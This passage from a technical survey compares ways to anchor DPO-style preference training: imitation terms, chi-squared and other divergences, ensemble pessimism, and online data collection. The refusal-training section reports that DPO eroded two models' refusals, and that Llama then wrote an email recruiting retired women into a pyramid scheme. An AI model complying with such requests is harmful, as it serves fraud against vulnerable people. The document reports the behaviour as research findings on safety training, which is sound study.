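| Gemma-7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

With the imitation term, the log-probability of the chosen responses stayed notably higher than under DPO alone, so the term reduced displacement as intended. Its effect on quality was small. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred DPO+SFT to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 prompts per model, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. All the differences point the same way, but they are small compared with DPO's own gains.

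The benefit was clearer in mathematics. For Gemma, Liu and colleagues divided the SFT loss by the length of the answer and gave it a weight of 0.2. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, DPO left accuracy at 45.3%, about the same as the reference model's, and DPO+SFT raised it to 49.9%. On the main versions of two other tests, one of science questions and one of Python programming, DPO+SFT did no better than DPO.

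### What the other terms hold in place

Several other methods add a term for the same purpose, but they tie the policy to different things.

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive penalizes the policy only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. In the notation used so far, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

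When the winner's probability is above its reference value, this loss is plain DPO. When it is below, the winner's gradient counts $1+\lambda$ times as much as the loser's. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that the penalty is in the same expression as the loser's score, so the policy can offset it by making the loser still less likely. They propose replacing the loser's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference. The mixture cannot fall to zero, which limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by suppressing the loser. With equal weights in the mixture and a single recorded pair, the winner's probability cannot drop below half its reference value as long as the loss keeps falling.

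Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, anchor both recorded answers together. Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty on the squared logarithm of

$$\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The bar marks a length-normalized probability, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Moving probability from the loser to the winner incurs no penalty, but raising or lowering their sum does.

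A fourth option is to imitate the initial model's responses, which Liu and colleagues' derivation allows as a baseline. The toy case shows how much the choice matters.

| What the added term anchors to | Policies (a, b, c) with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| The chosen response | (1, 0, 0) |
| The reference's probability for the chosen response, from below only (DPO-Positive) | Any with b at 0 and a above 0 |
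| The reference's total probability for both responses (N-DPO) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| The reference's own responses | c stays at 0.1, and a gains from b by an amount that depends on the weight |

DPO-Positive leaves in place the freedom that caused the problem. The last two anchors leave the unjudged response's probability unchanged, and only imitating the chosen response lowers it. This helps if the chosen responses are better than what the model would otherwise write.

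N-DPO's penalty does not literally conserve probability for real answers. If the winner's average token probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and the loser's falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the penalty is zero, even though a 200-token winner has become about 2,500 times as likely.

### Evidence from reasoning and translation

The largest reported effect comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write up to 30 solutions to each problem and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They then trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a likelihood term, the SFT loss on the winning solution divided by that solution's length. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one round. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

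| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the winners, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The fourth row shows that imitation before DPO did not replace imitation during it. SFT alone made both right and wrong solutions more likely, while the combined loss separated their probabilities. On GSM8K, the combined loss did much better than either part alone, but on MATH, SFT accounted for most of the gain.

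Preventing displacement explains only part of the term's benefit. Without the likelihood term, the winners' log-probability fell on GSM8K but rose slightly on ARC-Challenge and MATH. DPO alone still failed to improve the model on MATH, so the term must have helped there in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to write correct solutions. Pang and colleagues add that their training answers came mostly from the model itself, and that they do not know whether the term is necessary when answers come from elsewhere.

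A translation study provides some evidence on that. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, collected three translations of each sentence: one by GPT-4, one by the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve, and one by a person. Two automatic judges picked the best and the worst. Their loss, CPO, drops the reference policy altogether and adds an SFT loss on the better translation. For translations out of English, one of the judges gave these average scores:

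| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 92.76 |
| SFT on the better translations | 92.54 |
| DPO | 92.25 |
| DPO+SFT | 93.53 |
| CPO | 94.05 |

In translations from English, DPO and SFT each made the model slightly worse on their own but improved it together. In translations into English, SFT alone produced most of the gain. CPO scored at least as well as DPO+SFT in both directions and used half the memory, so the reference policy had no visible benefit once the imitation term was in place. The judges that graded the translations had also selected the training data, which could inflate the scores. But when bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese sentences translated into English, the average rating also rose, from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

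The imitation can also come from how developers collect preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model, DPO's gradient is close to the gradient of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the rejected responses' contribution largely cancels.

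### How much weight to give it

Im and colleagues report much worse results for DPO+SFT. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO+SFT | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

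With an imitation weight of zero, DPO+SFT is DPO, so a search that included very small weights should have found a setting about as good as DPO. The drop from 21.7% to 4.1% suggests that the imitation term outweighed the preference term. So does Llama's accuracy at ranking UltraFeedback pairs, which was 75% with DPO but 38%, below chance, with DPO+SFT. The result shows that the imitation term can do serious harm, but not how a well-chosen weight compares with N-DPO. DPO+SFT did better than DPO on knowledge and reasoning tests, where it raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points while DPO lowered it by 2.8.

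N-DPO beat DPO on all three models. It also normalizes the DPO loss for length, but Im and colleagues found that normalization without the penalty performed worse. Displacement was concentrated in a few tokens. Under DPO, the log-probability of most tokens in a response changed by less than 2.5, while that of the token that fell most typically dropped by about 10. N-DPO's main effect was to limit these large drops. This helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely.

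Other work confirms that the weight matters. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the SFT loss was about as large as the DPO loss when training began. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the SFT term's gradient on the winner's log-probability is at least ten times as large as DPO's. The imbalance grows during training because DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns a pair, while the SFT term's stays constant.

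That calculation does not apply to Pang and colleagues' recipe, although it has the same $\beta$ and the same nominal weight. They divide the imitation term by the solution's length, so for a 200-token solution its effective weight is 0.005, a tenth of the DPO term's initial weight. Weights from different papers can be compared only after adjusting for this normalization.

*LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice mathematics questions, alternates between SFT and DPO, so it doesn't need a weight on the SFT term. It argues that the two gradients can conflict when a single step combines them. Alternating gave more consistent results than DPO+SFT or DPO-Positive. For some data, changing the dataset may work better than adding any of these terms. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering out harmful pairs worked better than adding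 an SFT loss.

### Use in recent training recipes

Some developers have adopted the term, usually in Pang and colleagues' form. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a family of general-purpose models trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and a likelihood term weighted at 0.2, and calls the term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) uses a weight of 1, the better of the two values tried, to train an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) adds a small likelihood term when training another grading model, explicitly to prevent over-optimization. Developers can often check whether a grading model's verdict is correct, as they could with the answers in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

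*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the imitation term for a task without a single right answer, training models to be less inclined to side with the user. It reports better results than with DPO alone.

These examples don't show how common the term is, and other developers strengthen or reshape DPO without it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reruns the recipe for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe's loss is length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the response's length, with $\beta = 5$. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this is the same as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.025$.

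## The case that the usual anchors are too weak

DPO's built-in anchor is a KL penalty, and the imitation terms described so far mostly supplement it. Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is the wrong thing to penalize. When a model gets worse as it trains on fixed preference data, the data may contain too little information for it to do better, or the training method may use that information badly. Results from offline reinforcement learning suggest that the method is often at fault, because pessimistic algorithms can provably do better with the same data. Huang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to make a method pessimistic, and that a chi-squared penalty can do so with a one-line change to DPO.

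### How far a reward's accuracy carries over

A good anchor penalizes a policy for moving to responses where the learned reward may be wrong. KL divergence can penalize this far too little. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times, and a new policy gives it once in ten. The KL divergence between them is only about 1. If the learned reward overrates that response by 1 and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.001. Its average error on the new policy's responses is 0.1, which is 100 times as large.

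The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, the policy's average probability ratio to the reference, captures this. For the policy in the example it is about 10,000, and its square root is 100. The general rule takes one line to derive. Write $e(y)$ for the reward's error on a response and reweight the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

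The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the first square root on the right is $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Since $C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, a chi-squared penalty directly limits this loss of accuracy.

The penalty also grows faster than the reward error it guards against. If the learned reward's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is $\varepsilon$, it can overrate a policy by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Apart from a constant, the penalty subtracts $\beta C^\pi/2$, so the remaining overrating is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.05. A KL penalty gives no comparable bound because $C^\pi$ can grow exponentially with the KL.

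### From log z to z + log z

Huang and colleagues call their method χPO, for chi-squared preference optimization. Its derivation follows DPO's but starts from a more general penalty. Let $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and let the penalty be the average of a function $f(z)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy. KL divergence corresponds to $f(z) = z\log z$, and chi-squared divergence to $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$.

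1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective. So $r(x,y) - \beta f'(z)$ has the same value for every response that has some probability.
2. The reward is therefore $\beta f'(z)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO.
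3. For KL divergence, $f'(z) = \log z + 1$. The 1 also cancels, which leaves DPO.
4. For chi-squared divergence, $f'(z) = z - 1$, which is still finite at $z = 0$. The best policy may then give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula no longer recovers their rewards.
5. Adding the KL and chi-squared penalties solves this problem. The derivative becomes $z + \log z$, which falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability.

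The loss on a recorded pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

with the difference between the two scores clipped to lie between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible true reward. The KL part is there only to make the derivation work. Huang and colleagues show that any positive weight on it gives nearly the same guarantee.

In DPO, raising a response's log-probability by a small amount raises its implicit reward by $\beta$ times that amount. In χPO the multiplier is $\beta(1+z)$. If a response is nine times as likely as under the reference ($z=9$), the same small increase adds ten times as much implicit reward as in DPO, so the model can fit the same preference with a much smaller change in probability. Far below the reference probability, $z$ is close to zero and the multiplier is almost the same as DPO's. The new term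 therefore mainly limits how much probability a response can gain and does little to stop a preferred response from losing probability.

### The cap on a response's growth

The two penalties allow very different changes for the same reward. The ratios $z$ average 1 over the reference's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. No other response's reward exceeds that one's by more than $R$, so for every response, $\log z$ is at most $R/\beta$ under the KL penalty and $z + \log z$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty.

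| Penalty | Largest possible ratio to the reference | With $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $e^{R/\beta}$ | about 22,000 |
| KL plus chi-squared | about $1 + R/\beta$ | about 11 |

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how much the difference matters when the learned reward is wrong. One prompt has four responses, with true rewards of 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and a version that swaps B and C. The reference gives B and C with probability 0.005 each, so there is about a 13% chance that neither appears in 100 comparisons. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows the best policies for the wrong reward with $\beta = 0.1$.

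| Policy | A | B | C | D | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

No method could learn from these data that B is best, but a cautious one can choose A. The KL-penalized policy ends up worse than the reference because it shifts probability to C, which nobody has judged. It also makes both recorded responses, A and D, less likely, so the example shows likelihood displacement too. A larger $\beta$ helps, but no value raises the KL-penalized policy's true average reward above about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from C also keeps it from moving fully to A.

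### The guarantee

The main theorem gives χPO a single-policy guarantee. With the best choice of $\beta$, its policy falls short of a comparison policy, with high probability, by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and $n$ is the number of comparisons. A policy with a coefficient of 4 therefore needs four times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same bound. Unlike the guarantee for DPO plus SFT, this one does not need convexity. It shares the assumptions of Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded true rewards and an exactly minimized loss, and it also needs the following:

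- The reference policy wrote the recorded responses.
- The policies the model can represent include the exact solution for the mixed penalty.
- For every policy the learner could choose, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by no more than a fixed amount.

As with DPO plus SFT, the constants are large because the bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$, which developers don't know, so in practice the bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt{n}$ instead. The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry condition. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can take any form, including circular ones.

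The limit on implicit rewards is the hardest condition for training to enforce, because it also applies to responses outside the data, which the loss does not cover. In Liu and colleagues' toy case, the χPO loss without clipping, like the DPO loss, approaches zero as b's probability approaches zero, even if the policy gives the worst response, c, 99% of the time. The theorem excludes such policies by restricting which ones the learner may choose, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the limit for every pair of responses may be impractical.

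### The counterexample to DPO plus SFT

The four-response example also shows why DPO plus SFT needs its convexity condition. Suppose the model can represent only two policies, the best KL-penalized policy for each of the two reward functions. These policies give A and D the same probabilities and differ only in swapping B's probability with C's. If neither B nor C appears in the data, both policies have the same DPO loss and the same SFT loss, so no weight on the SFT term can make the combined loss lower for the right policy than for the wrong one.

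Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to cover large values of $\beta$, where the KL penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference policy. They prove that, with a probability of at least 6%, DPO plus SFT does worse than always answering A by at least 1/16 when $\beta$ is small, and by at least a constant divided by $\log n$ when it is large. The data cover the policy that always answers A well, with a coefficient of 2, so a single-policy guarantee would require the gap to shrink much faster as $n$ grows.

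A convex class of rewards would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives A, B and C a reward of 0.5 each. This average fits the data equally well and leaves less room to improve on the reference, so it would be chosen under the adversarial argument behind the SFT term. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the probabilities in the table, the resulting policy would answer A 97% of the time. DPO plus SFT relies on selecting a conservative reward and fails here because the class doesn't contain one, whereas χPO can select the wrong reward and still do little damage.

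The counterexample is consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which assumes convexity, but it shows that the theorem would be false without some such condition. The example has only two policies and requires the learner to break a tie the wrong way. A language model can represent far more policies, possibly including something close to the cautious average. So we can't assume that DPO plus SFT works for neural networks in general, but the example doesn't show that the method usually fails.

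### Summarization with a small model

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
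| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, χPO and DPO did about equally well. χPO did better with longer training or a smaller $\beta$, where DPO collapsed. χPO still lost 8 points between two and four passes at the larger $\beta$, so it reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Its best result was less than a point above DPO's best, which suggests that its main benefit here was tolerance of bad settings.

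The theorem doesn't directly explain these results, partly because Pythia did not write the summaries in the dataset, which is older than the model. Huang and colleagues also found the exact loss unstable, so they replaced $z + \log z$ with $z^{\alpha} + \gamma\log z$, limited the size of the power term, and tried several combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each $\beta$. The settings they list suggest that most runs used $\alpha = 1/4$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that raises the bound on a response's growth from 11 to about 14,600, not far below the KL penalty's 22,000. As $\beta$ falls, the bound grows only as a power of $1/\beta$, while the KL penalty's grows exponentially. This may explain why χPO held up at $\beta = 0.005$. But DPO has no equivalents of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to tune, so Huang and colleagues had more chances to find a good setting for χPO.

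### When nobody knows what wrote the data

Barla and colleagues object that χPO and DPO plus SFT both rely on knowing where the data came from. χPO measures distance from the reference policy, and that distance tracks uncertainty only if the reference policy generated the data. The guarantee for DPO plus SFT needs a baseline policy that the data cover well. Developers often train on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot obtain.

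In a test with three possible responses, the best has an average reward of 1.5 and the other two have 1. The data source gives the best response 93% of the time, so the data cover it well, but the reference gives it only 0.025% of the time. χPO treats the response as uncertain and fails to choose it, because the cap limits how much its probability can grow. With $\beta = 0.001$, even exact reward estimates would let that probability grow only about 500-fold, to 12%. When the reference matched the data source, χPO worked well and beat DPO.

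Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which uses disagreement between models as its measure of uncertainty. It works as follows.

1. Divide the preference data into equal parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one policy on each part, using a DPO loss that demands a slightly smaller gap between winner and loser. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, called adapters.
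3. Score each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment that makes their scores comparable.
4. Rescale these scores to sum to one.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). If we leave out the adjustment, the lower probabilities for the three responses are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13. The response that both policies favour gains probability, and each response that only one policy favours becomes less likely than it was under that policy.

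PEPO's single-policy guarantee requires no knowledge of the data source, but it holds only in the tabular setting, where the learner treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a finite table.

| Method | Policies covered by the guarantee | What the developer must know about the data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus SFT | Those from a convex class of rewards | A baseline policy that the data cover well |
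| χPO | General classes that contain the target policy | The policy that wrote the data |
| PEPO | All policies over a finite table | Nothing |

Nobody has a method of this kind that works for general classes of policies without knowledge of the data source, and Barla and colleagues call this the most important open question. PEPO's guarantee is of little practical use for language models because its bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. The theorem also requires more policies as the number of responses grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even ten-token answers to a single prompt would need more than 750 policies, while the experiments used two to four.

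The experimental results are better than this might suggest. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct compare each trained model with the model it started from on the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. The table shows the win rate at each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

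The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they reflect only variation between prompts because each method was trained only once. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, without the later drop seen with DPO. With the two 7B models, using more than two policies made the results worse, probably because each policy had less data. PEPO also did well with Yi-34B. Splitting the data among the policies helps expose errors that come from particular examples, but all the policies start from the same model, so taking the minimum across them may not remove an error they share.

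PEPO needs most of its extra computation when the finished model writes answers. Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible, so the exact version draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest score divided by that policy's probability for the answer. In the example with three responses, it would accept 75% of draws. As training continued, the policies agreed less and the acceptance rate fell towards zero. The program often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and evaluating an 8B model on the 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU.

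Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation for their main results, which takes the minimum one token at a time. The same evaluation then took about an hour and a quarter, though DPO still generated answers faster. A looser acceptance rule, based on the mean and spread of the policies' probabilities, needed only 1.2 attempts per answer and gave a better win rate than the token-level version, but it took about 4 hours. Training compute hardly changes, since each policy is trained on only part of the data. PEPO produces a group of policies and a sampling rule rather than a single model, so it is unsuitable if developers want to train the result further.

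### Changing the divergence to resist displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (ICLR 2026) revisits the choice of $f$ to address displacement. It proves that earlier work's requirement that $f$ be convex, or curve upwards everywhere, is unnecessary. Under mild smoothness conditions, a function leads to a DPO-style loss if and only if its derivative falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Pure chi-squared divergence fails this condition.

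*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* also shows that, for every method of this type, including χPO, the same loss follows from an objective that sums the penalty over the recorded responses only. The loss is therefore identical whether or not the penalty covers responses outside the data, and choosing a stronger divergence does not change this.

The paper then analyzes the best policy under the penalty that covers only recorded responses. If some unrecorded response has a learned reward at least as high as theirs, this policy gives every recorded response at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest. For $z\log z$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so the winner and the loser each lose at least 63% of their reference probability. The mixed chi-squared function has its minimum at about 0.57. The paper calls $f$ displacement-resistant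 if its minimum is at 1 or above.

Adding a multiple of $z - 1$ to $f$ moves its minimum without changing the full divergence or the loss. For example, $z\log z - z + 1$ also gives KL divergence and the ordinary DPO loss, but its minimum is at 1. Whether DPO passes this test therefore depends on how its penalty is written. Even when $c = 1$, the result shows only that recorded responses end up no more likely than before, so their probability can still fall. The case for the new method has to be based on how its loss behaves.

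That method, SquaredPO, uses $f(z) = \tfrac12(\log z)^2$, which gives each response a score of $\beta(\log z)/z$. This is DPO's score with $\beta$ divided by $z$, so the effective $\beta$ rises as a response becomes less likely. A winner at one tenth of its reference probability scores about $-23\beta$, compared with $-2.3\beta$ in DPO, and raising its probability reduces the loss more quickly. The loser's score changes in the same way, so suppressing the loser also reduces the loss more quickly.

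The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. They report less displacement and over-optimization than with DPO, and competitive results on general benchmarks. As with χPO, the evidence that the method improves stability is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model at well-chosen settings.

All these divergences compare the probabilities of exact texts, so they can penalize the policy as much for making a harmless paraphrase more likely as for making a serious error more likely. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalizes differences between the hidden states of the policy and the reference, which may reflect meaning better. Auxiliary networks are trained to tell the two sets of hidden states apart, and the policy is trained to make them harder to tell apart.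 Adding the penalty to existing methods improved their AlpacaEval 2.0 results. But the hidden states come from the recorded responses, so this anchor, like the others, doesn't measure what the policy itself would write.

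## The case for better data instead of a stronger anchor

An anchor limits the damage from training on a fixed set of preference data. The opposing view is that the damage starts in the data, such as when a dataset pairs nearly identical answers or contains nothing like the answers the trained model will write. An anchor doesn't fix these flaws. Developers could instead discard the harmful pairs, or collect new ones from the model as it learns.

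### Training models to refuse

The clearest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues, who used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers built the data in four steps.

1. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and set 15% aside for testing.
2. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt.
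3. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal.
4. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner.

Nothing in these data favoured compliance over refusal, and the experiment was not designed to keep the models helpful. Yet after one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama had refused in both of its original answers, but it wrote the email after training.

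The models usually refused at the start, which helps explain this. Both answers were therefore refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. This is the No-and-Never problem with longer answers. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

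### Filtering compared with an imitation term

Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies: adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers, filtering the pairs by CHES (their measure of how similar a pair's hidden states are), and replacing the pairs. In the new pairs, one answer to each prompt was a refusal and the other was not. Other models had written these answers, and people had labelled them. The table gives the results for Llama.

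| Training | Average change in the preferred answers' log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | Fell from 74.4% to 33.4% |
| DPO+SFT on all pairs | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −27.7 | Rose by more than with DPO+SFT |
| DPO on the replacement pairs | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The imitation term stopped both the displacement and the loss of refusals. Filtering still gave the better refusal rate, even though the preferred answers kept losing probability. The pairs left after filtering mostly contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so probability lost by one refusal could move to another. Where the probability went mattered more for safety than how much of it the recorded answers kept.

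The comparison was reasonably fair to the imitation term, because the researchers tried three weights for it and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. But the filter was drastic, keeping 5% of about 370 training pairs, or fewer than 20. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Training on so few pairs also means fewer updates, which could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall but not why it rose.

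It's also unclear how far the result generalizes beyond refusal. Refusal is unusual because a judge can sort nearly every answer into one of two types, which makes an uninformative pair easy to recognize. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, and they did not test whether filtering by CHES helps there. If most pairs in a dataset are useful for training, a filter that discards 85% of them could do more harm than good.

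### What a model can learn from its own answers

In the refusal experiment, training on pairs of Llama's own answers did harm and training on pairs from other models did not, though the comparison isn't clean because the second run also used a learning rate one fifth as high. The result may not count against training models on answers they write as training proceeds, because Llama wrote its answers only once, before training. When it began to comply with unsafe requests, the dataset no longer described its behaviour. New answers collected at that point would have included many compliant ones, and the judge would have ranked them below refusals.

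In online training, the current policy writes new responses, a person or an automated judge evaluates them, the policy is updated, and the cycle repeats. This tends to expose the policy's errors, because a policy that overrates a response also writes it more often, which makes the response more likely to be judged.

In Liu and colleagues' toy case, the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives the worst response, c, half the time, but its DPO loss on the one recorded comparison is zero, so further training on that comparison would leave it unchanged. If we sample pairs of responses from the policy, however, half of the pairs will contain both a and c. With $\beta = 1$, the policy's implicit rewards predict that a wins such a pair 18% of the time, while the true figure is 73%. The new labels will therefore favor a more often than predicted, and training on them moves probability from c to a.

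This correction depends on the policy writing varied responses. Fresh samples expose responses that the policy overrates, but they do little for good responses that it never tries. A policy that gives c 99% of the time and a 1% of the time produces a pair containing both about once in 50 attempts. Xie and colleagues prove that the problem can be far worse. In a task with only two responses, they construct a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. Online DPO then has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

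Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, is almost the reverse of an imitation anchor. In each round, XPO pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and it adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference's responses. Liu and colleagues' SFT term raises the probability of these responses when its baseline is the reference policy. The terms differ because a learner with a fixed dataset should assume the worst about responses nobody has judged, since it will never find out how good they are. If the learner can ask for new judgments, it can assume the best, because those judgments will soon correct it when a response is bad. In a small experiment, XPO matched other forms of online DPO with significantly less preference data.

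Kim and colleagues recommend updating the reference as well. In their version of online DPO, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, so the policy can later reach responses that it couldn't at first. The anchor remains, but it only limits how far the policy moves in one round.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues state the advantage of sampling as a theorem about coverage. They define two conditions that bound the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every prompt and response. Global coverage requires the bound to hold for all policies, which means the reference must give every possible response at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

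"The Importance of Online Data" proves that DPO needs global coverage, and the proof shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the reference gives only two of three possible responses, and DPO has learned their implicit rewards almost perfectly, with each too low by 0.05. The gap between the two rewards is exactly right, so comparing the two responses can't reveal the error. But an implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. With $\beta = 0.1$, each response therefore has only $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 39% goes to the third response. The reference never gives that response, so the KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

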